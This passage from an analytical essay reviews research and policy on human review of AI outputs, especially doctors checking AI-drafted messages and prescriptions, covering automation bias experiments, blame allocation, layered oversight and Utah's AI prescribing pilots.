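Green argues more broadly that a human oversight requirement can make an algorithm acceptable when it would otherwise face scrutiny. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores and about the defendant's right to due process. It allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as they received a list of warnings, exercised their own discretion and did not let the score determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial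 judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score never changes a sentence, judges have no reason to look at it. If it does, its accuracy matters, and the judge's discretion does not make it more accurate. Green thinks the court should have examined more closely the tool's quality and whether it belonged in sentencing. He likewise says that agencies should improve or stop using tools that need frequent overrides.

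He also describes how an agency can promote a tool while excusing its limitations. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, the service called it a "second opinion" for staff to review.

User review can displace a better safeguard even when users are good at it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vendor could cut a feature's error rate from 10% to 2% but doesn't because users are checking the output. If those users correct 60% of the errors and introduce no new ones, 4% of the outputs will still be wrong, twice as many as if the vendor had fixed the feature and nobody had reviewed it.

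Green is not entirely consistent. He first attributes the false sense of security to people's inability to oversee algorithms. Later he argues that effective oversight would make matters worse in one respect, because critics would find it harder to object to an unjust tool. If the later argument is right, proving that reviewers catch errors would not answer his objection.

However, a duty of human review can only displace a safeguard that someone would otherwise have adopted. Green shows how policymakers and courts justified these tools, but he does not examine whether places that require human review test their algorithms less than places that don't. Without judicial discretion to rely on, the Wisconsin court might have demanded better evidence about COMPAS or allowed the scores with fewer conditions.

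Of the laws described earlier, the American exemption for clinical software comes closest to what Green describes, because the clinician's review partly replaces the regulator's. Oversight is one of several duties under the EU's AI Act, so it could displace the others only if companies did them badly because they were counting on the reviewer.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of Green's concern. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering the new problems the combination creates. Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system.

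But they also list reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors, such as respecting the dignity of those affected, having someone accountable and deliberately slowing a process down. A patient may want a doctor to read her message even if the doctor never finds a mistake in the draft. Such a review would be nominal by the definition used here, but it would still have value. A hospital that values it for this reason should not count it as protection against wrong doses.

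Poor review might also make the software worse. Vendors can use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may lead the systems to produce more of it. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. For embedded features, the risk depends on whether the vendor uses accepted drafts in this way.

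### The duty misplaces blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person in an automated system often takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. A car's crumple zone does the opposite, collapsing in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could not work and the pilots had to fly by hand, without the usual automatic protection against stalling. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes. One pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it.

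The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but it brought the readings back into range and set off the warning again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

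French investigators cited the crew's actions, but also their training, their communication and the feedback the plane gave them. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Some mentioned only much later in the story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot had worked correctly and only the pilots could have failed.

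Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to recover, but she objects to how much of the blame they received. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply has more control than they did, because she can stop and delete it, but she has little control over why the drafts go wrong. If a hospital changes a prompt and the drafts stop mentioning side effects, a doctor who misses one omission has made a mistake, and so has whoever changed the prompt without testing it. Even in a hospital that normally tests its software well, she could correct 99 such drafts and still take all the blame for missing the omission in the hundredth.

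Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a wrong face recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, which would mean officers had to reject about 24 of every 25 matches. They should have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them a tool that was nearly always wrong. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should recognise this to avoid "scapegoating".

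Users do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while displaying to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer took the blame in lawsuits and press reports. Elish suggests this was because the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation, and because the technicians could not have seen the fault. Users of drafting features are easier to blame, because anyone can later point out that a wrong dose in a drafted letter was visible on the screen.

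Elish writes mainly about how the American public assigns blame, and the law may assign liability differently. There is also a practical reason to hold users responsible. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions. A hospital that blames its doctors more than they deserve might therefore still get them to read more carefully. But this can only help with errors the doctor is able to find. If a draft is wrong because of a fact she had no way of knowing, blaming her will not protect the next patient and may keep the hospital from looking for the cause.

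## Two proposals for relying less on the individual user

People who accept much of the sceptics' case disagree about what to do. Some would keep user review, but only under certain conditions and alongside other checks. Others would have users review less as AI improves, and stop reviewing some tasks altogether.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view, a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation to choose the right action (epistemic access), be able to decide on an action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

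Suppose a doctor opens an AI-drafted reply that contains a wrong dose. She has causal power over that reply because she can correct or delete it. These are real options, unlike the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues exclude, such as a stop button that doesn't work. But she has no power over the next draft if, like the Groningen doctors, she cannot change the prompts. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the output and pass problems on to the vendor. By that standard, the doctor also needs a way to report bad drafts to someone who will read the reports.

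Epistemic access is harder to secure. The doctor needs to know that the dose is wrong, or at least that she should look it up, though she doesn't need to know how the model works. A colleague covering her inbox may not know either, and information in the chart doesn't help if the doctor has no time to open it.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean more than strength of character. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Severe lack of sleep has a similar effect. A doctor on her sixtieth message of the evening may fail the self-control condition without being lazy or careless.

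The doctor presumably wants to keep the patient safe, but she also wants to finish her inbox. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, which can arise when the same person uses and oversees a system, as is normal with embedded features. They describe a hiring manager who is supposed to correct unfair rankings, but whose job is to invite only the candidates who look best. Making the doctor answer for her decisions might help, but it could also backfire. If she has to file a report whenever she overrides the system, she may approve a draft she doubts because she can't easily explain why she doubts it.

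Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. This provides a test for the misplaced blame that Elish complains about. A doctor who had no way of knowing that a draft was wrong is not morally responsible for missing the error, even if hospital policy names her as the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility may differ.

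The conditions are deliberately vague. How much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how a hospital would decide. The hospital would have to measure how many errors a doctor catches in drafts, because her training record can't show that she knows enough to catch them. The conditions are more useful for working out why a review step is failing. Doctors who miss errors because they have thirty seconds per message need more time, but if the problem is that they don't know the patients, the hospital should send the drafts to someone who does.

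### Three layers of oversight

Even a doctor who meets all four conditions for one draft cannot see a problem that only shows up across hundreds of drafts. Gaube and colleagues therefore add a systemic layer and a compliance layer to the user's real-time checks. The table shows all three layers for the head-scan tool in their example.

| Layer | Who does it | What they can see | What they can do |
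|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist who reports the scan | One patient's scan, history and AI output | Override the output or seek a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Patterns across cases, such as clusters of overrides or a change in how often the tool raises alerts | Retrain or redesign the tool, or restrict or suspend its use |
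| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, impose sanctions or withdraw certification |

The same division works for drafted replies. Only the doctor reviewing the draft can stop a wrong dose before it reaches the patient, because a safety team that meets once a month will learn of it after the patient has taken the tablets.

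But the safety team is better placed to notice a fault that affects many drafts. Suppose a change to the prompts had caused 3% of the Groningen drafts to leave out side effects. The hundred doctors sent 919 replies, or about nine each, so roughly three-quarters of them would never have seen the fault, and most of the others would have seen it once. Someone who looked at all of the roughly 28 incomplete drafts together might suspect the prompt, while a doctor who saw only one would have little reason to.

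A compliance officer can notice other problems that may not show in the drafts themselves, such as a clinic using a feature for children when the vendor tested it only on adults.

Each layer also has weaknesses. Radiologists may trust the tool too much or grow tired of its alerts. Gaube and colleagues warn that the systemic team's combined figures can hide clinically important errors, and that compliance staff may receive reports late or incomplete. The systemic team also depends on what users tell it. A doctor who deletes a bad draft without reporting it protects one patient, but the team may never learn about the error.

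In the formula for remaining error, the user's review determines c and w, while the systemic layer can lower p, the share of outputs that are wrong before review. A hospital with only the real-time layer relies on its doctors to correct the same fault each time it occurs.

EU law requires less than this for human oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the seminar where this framework began, includes a legal analysis by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg. She points out that people can check every output or only a sample, either during use, afterwards, or when someone affected contests a decision. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require only oversight during use, and the overseer can be an employee who uses the system for her own work or someone from outside. A hospital might therefore satisfy these two articles with reviewers who check outputs only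 during use.

### When responsibility is shared

The main objection to layers is that spreading responsibility across them may leave no one responsible. If the doctor assumes that the safety team has tested the drafts, and the safety team assumes that the doctors are reading them, both may do less than they would have done alone.

Gaube and colleagues accept that this can happen. They developed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on four cases. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between two people the organisation had formally named as overseers. In air traffic control, they list unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as one way oversight can fail.

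They propose writing the roles down in a template. For each layer, it records which signals people monitor, how often, who has authority to stop the system, and when to pass a problem on. Filling in the template exposed the risk in the hiring case.

Sterz and colleagues argue instead that sharing responsibility need not dilute it. If a doctor and her hospital each have the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm, both are responsible for preventing it.

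This is a good answer to the moral question, but it doesn't settle what people will do. Two people who are both fully responsible can still each leave the job to the other. Written roles are more likely to change behaviour, if the people named have the time and authority to act. However, Gaube and her co-authors tested the template in paper exercises that they completed themselves, and didn't measure whether organisations that use it let fewer errors through.

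### The case for ending routine review

Under layered oversight, a doctor still reads every draft. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues question whether a doctor should. They argue that AI alone is likely to do cognitive work, such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing a treatment, better than doctors do, with or without AI. Once AI is consistently better, they say, having a doctor correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some, perhaps many, of these tasks autonomously by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

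The earlier arithmetic shows how review could make care worse. A user who catches a third of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct drafts raises the error rate of a good feature from 2% to about 3.3%. In 1,000 drafts, she fixes about 7 of the 20 bad ones but spoils about 20 of the 980 good ones. If each draft took her 53 seconds to read, as in Groningen, she would spend almost 15 hours reading them.

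With these habits, review reduces errors only if the feature is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time, the break-even point given by w/(c + w). If she spoils only one correct draft in 500, the break-even point falls to about 0.6%, and her review of the same feature would cut the error rate from 2% to about 1.5%. The case for ending review, like the case for relying on professionals, therefore depends heavily on how often users spoil correct output.

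Emanuel and colleagues expect users to do this often. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), which summarises their evidence, describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel and colleagues also expect doctors to lose skill as they rely on AI, which would widen the gap between them and the AI.

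The best-known evidence on combining people with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Medical Economics reports that combining the two improved results when people outperformed the AI, but that adding a person made results significantly worse when the AI was better. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

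The meta-analysis sets a demanding standard because it compares each team with whichever scored higher in that experiment, the person alone or the AI alone. A team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the doctor alone, which would make the feature worth having. The standard also puts teams at a small statistical disadvantage, since the higher score may be higher partly by chance. The AI systems in those experiments are now several generations old. Newer AI probably outperforms people on more tasks, so more of today's work may fall into the category where adding a person did harm. But a hospital can't learn from these averages whether its own doctors improve the drafts its AI produces.

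Emanuel and colleagues also need to show that AI is better than doctors. In one study they cite, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of the cases. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomised trial is more persuasive because it involved real care. Patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it.

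These comparisons test AI against doctors, but not against doctors who review AI output, so they support only half of the argument. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better. Two of its four authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

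### What average accuracy hides

The formula counts every error equally, so it may undervalue review. The user in the example above repaired about 7 drafts and spoiled about 20, but her review would still do more good than harm if the errors she repaired were, on average, more than three times as serious as those she introduced. This is quite plausible. A doctor who removes a drug the patient is allergic to, but makes three clear sentences clumsy, has still helped the patient. However, the user has to catch the serious errors, and omissions in particular are easy to miss.

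*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that AI fails mostly on rare and atypical patients, who were scarce in its training data. For example, children's wrists have growth plates that adults' wrists lack, and a system trained on patients of mixed ages can wrongly flag many healthy children. Its overall accuracy may still look excellent if few of its patients are children. The paper also argues that population statistics cannot provide the certainty that a decision about one patient demands.

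Their second argument is weaker than they suggest, because doctors can't provide certainty either. Their first argument is better. If the AI's errors are concentrated among unusual patients whom a doctor can recognise, reviewing those patients' cases is much more useful than reviewing the rest.

This suggests reviewing selectively instead of ending review. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. But the probability holds on average, so for an unusual patient the set can still contain a single wrong answer, which nobody would review. Toma and Yusupov suggest a second algorithm to flag patients who differ from those in the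 training data. They also share Bainbridge's worry that automating the routine cases leaves people with only the hardest ones and too little practice.

Ending review also removes a way of finding out that the system has broken. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. A user who still catches only a third of the errors will repair 33 drafts in every 1,000 instead of 7. She will miss most of the errors, but anyone who counts her repairs can see the increase. If nobody reviews the drafts, the hospital needs another way to detect the fault, or it will have to wait for patients to complain.

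The American Medical Association objects more directly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His argument is mainly about care today and what patients want from it. Emanuel and colleagues could accept it and still be right about which arrangement will produce fewer errors in 2030.

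### Utah's staged withdrawal

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that reduces physician review of AI prescriptions in stages. An app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. This second stage lasts until the 500th patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

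Patients use the app directly, so it is not an embedded feature, but the stages could also apply to drafted replies. A doctor might approve every draft at first, then read replies after the software sends them, and finally read only a sample.

Utah chose a task where mistakes are unlikely to be serious. The AI can select only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. This largely avoids the objection about rare, serious errors. For the same reason, success with acne would be weak evidence about how AI would handle messages in which a patient might mention chest pain.

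The early stages can rule out only fairly high error rates. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (again at 95% confidence). After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the upper limit would be 0.6%.

Weekly samples are good at revealing large failures. In a hypothetical sample of 20 prescriptions, an error rate that jumped to 20% would produce about four mistakes. But if one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including one.

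In the pilot, Nolla is responsible when no doctor approves the prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring the service. Nolla's terms of use may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Many doctors who review AI drafts might prefer this arrangement. Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

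Such a withdrawal was contentious in an earlier Utah pilot. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months of results, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent review.

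Nolla likewise reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. The Utah Department of Commerce describes another Utah pilot that uses physicians' agreement with the AI to decide when they can review less of its work. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions before the AI can act without prior approval, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before they switch to reviewing monthly samples.

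Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if reviewers tend to follow the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers notice a third of the errors and never object to a correct decision. They agree with it about 98.3% of the time, enough to pass the first of those thresholds. Having reviewers choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would be a better test.

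## Whether professionals catch AI errors in controlled experiments

Several research groups have tested reviewers more directly, by planting errors in AI output and counting how many the professionals corrected.

### Four bad drafts in an inbox

The experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) most closely resembled a doctor's work answering messages. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics lists in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got the name of a medication wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had the symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening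 complication of diabetes.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the errors in four AI drafts. Between 13 and 15 of them missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and only one corrected all four. Five addressed a child's ketoacidosis, which one draft had overlooked. All primary care doctors are trained to recognise that condition, so training in the subject was not enough to make most of them notice the omission.

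Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people per draft, sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since 13 to 15 physicians missed the error in each draft, between four and eight edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that counted edits, as the Groningen team did, would have recorded those replies as reviewed and improved.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, users could catch a smaller share of errors when a feature is more reliable, which would be consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

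The experiment was small. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true share in the profession could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The experiment also had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many doctors would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch. The patients were fictitious, so no physician could draw on having met them. The results therefore apply more to a doctor covering a colleague's inbox than to one writing to patients she has known for years.

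### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

The physicians may have missed so much because nobody had taught them how language models go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors who had received that teaching, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

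Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the available recommendations were unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

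Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The scoring plan, which Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered as *Trust or Verify?*, gave doctors points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice and sensible next steps. Doctors averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

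These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, doctors who could consult wrong advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. The tasks were very different from those in Biro's experiment, which may be why this is much higher than the one third found there. Qazi's doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, and some never consulted the AI. The Groningen doctors typically finished a message in about two and a half minutes.

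Everyone in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial couldn't measure how much the course helped. It does show that considerable harm was still possible after the training. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), added a nudge meant to make them more careful.

### Would the same mistake from a colleague do as much damage?

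In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information has this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may well be misled too. Qazi and colleagues compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so they would have seen the same drop whether doctors trust AI too much or reason worse from bad information.

Adding two more groups of doctors would settle whether doctors defer more to AI than to a colleague. One group would get the same wrong suggestions under a colleague's name, and the other would get no suggestions, to provide a baseline. If doctors did worse when the wrong advice came from AI, the difference would measure their extra deference to it. Equally poor results with both sources would mean that AI had no special effect.

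A wrong dose harms a patient just as much if her doctor would also have missed it in a junior's draft. But whether professionals miss as many errors in a junior's work matters for choosing a remedy. A course on the weaknesses of AI might reduce misplaced faith in AI, but it would probably do less about a general tendency to build on whatever is already on the page. If professionals do miss juniors' errors as often, their long experience of signing off on other people's work is also weaker evidence that they can oversee software.

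Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran part of this design on schoolteachers. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 (four of five answers correct) and others saw work that deserved a 2 (one correct), so the 5 was always either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to either a colleague or an AI system.

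Goulas and colleagues then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be off by 3 points. With the harsh grade, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had, a raw difference of 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the researchers found a difference of 0.3 points, or 22%, which they report as their main result. With the lenient grade, teachers were off by 1.93 points under the colleague's name and 1.81 under the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

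For this task, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem mostly right. Teachers who saw the harsh grade left nearly half of a 3-point error uncorrected even when they believed a colleague had made it. Attributing the error to AI increased the uncorrected part by at most about a tenth of the original error, and only in one direction. Yet the task was easy, since the page showed which answers were correct and teachers only had to count them.

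However, Goulas and colleagues had no comparison group that graded the work without first seeing a 5. Some teachers may give credit for effort, or mark more strictly than the answer key, regardless of the grade they are shown. In this study, those habits would look like a failure to correct errors. The teachers also had little reason to grade carefully, since their reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. The median survey took about seven minutes.

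The extra deference to AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. An employer might pick these people to oversee an AI system. The finding is a reason not to assume that technically confident staff make better overseers, but it doesn't prove that they make worse ones, because the estimates for different groups overlap.

Goulas and colleagues have weaker evidence for their explanation than for their main result, and they call that evidence suggestive. They attribute about 73% of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was, reasoning that people may take harshness as a sign of competence. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether its grade was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been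 justifying that choice.

### How far experience protects

If professional competence makes oversight work, the most experienced users should be the hardest to mislead. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in a 2023 study that became a standard reference. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

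Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced group was therefore more than twice as likely to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Experts did better in a smaller experiment with brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers judged it normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readers, a couple of experts who were unusually resistant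 to the AI's suggestions could account for that result.

In both experiments, "experienced" meant experienced at reading that kind of image. General medical experience may protect less against AI errors. Schlicker and colleagues tested doctors from many specialties on heart sounds and found that adjusting for work experience did not change their conclusions. A hospital that assigns review to a senior doctor from another field may therefore get less protection than it expects.

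### An AI that gets worse during use

The experiments so far tested whether people catch individual errors, but Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people notice that the whole system is failing. Hospitals arguably need human oversight most in that situation.

The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its reliability in steps, from nine correct recommendations in the first ten to none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

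| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI | Compared with the AI alone | Compared with the unassisted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% | Worse | Not worse |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60% | Better | Worse |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50% | Better | Worse |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3% | Better | Worse |

The participants never passed both tests of success that Schlicker and colleagues propose. They made the AI's results worse while it was performing well, and would have done better to ignore it once it was performing badly.

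Participants had only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gave the correct one, and overruling a correct recommendation always gave an error. In the last ten recordings every recommendation was wrong, so the 58.3% accuracy means that participants caught 58.3% of the AI's errors. In the first ten, where only one recommendation was wrong, the 81.5% accuracy means that they overruled between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. If they caught it 58% of the time, they overruled about 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, review would improve on the AI's accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

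This counts against the argument that professionals who know their field should seldom change a correct output to a wrong one. Heart sounds are hard to interpret, and the participants rated their own skill at listening to them as middling, so people checking a dose against a medication list would probably make this mistake much less often. But an organisation has to measure how often this happens for each task rather than assume it is rare.

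Schlicker and colleagues also tested cognitive forcing. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. The researchers expected forcing to help, but it didn't. In the last ten recordings, participants who classified first had a final accuracy of 52.1%, barely better than guessing, compared with 64.6% for the others. If forcing had no effect, a gap at least this large between two groups of 24 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that forcing does harm.

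Participants' first answers stayed about as accurate as they had been at the start, but participants were replacing right answers with wrong ones. They also became less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse.

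Yet they went against the AI in 58% of the last ten recordings, compared with between 9% and 29% of the first ten. As in the earlier example of a faulty update, anyone counting these decisions would have seen the change, even though most users had noticed nothing.

Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge limits to the experiment. Reliability always fell in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results, and real malfunctions are rarely so complete. Participants heard only a recording and lacked the other information a doctor would use with a patient present. In a clinic, though, a doctor would also have other work and less time to think about the software.

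### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might overrule an AI more readily if they could see what happened to their patients. In the first experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. Immediately after each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

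The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest. Vinas and colleagues count 50 as the right answer for both, since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points.

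Physicians who followed the label made it look true. At those treatment rates, about 65 in every 100 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48 in every 100 of the others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover that the label was wrong, she had to compare recovery rates in the two groups among only the patients she had treated.

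Even that comparison might not have convinced a careful person. The average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 20 points or more by chance. A physician who assumed that someone had validated the classification had some reason to stick with it. Vinas and colleagues accept that their participants may have sensibly deferred to the system because they knew nothing else about the disease.

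In the second experiment, 118 physicians could give patients a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. These errors are harder to excuse than those in the first experiment because an average physician had about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients to compare, which should have been enough to cast serious doubt on an effect anywhere near that large.

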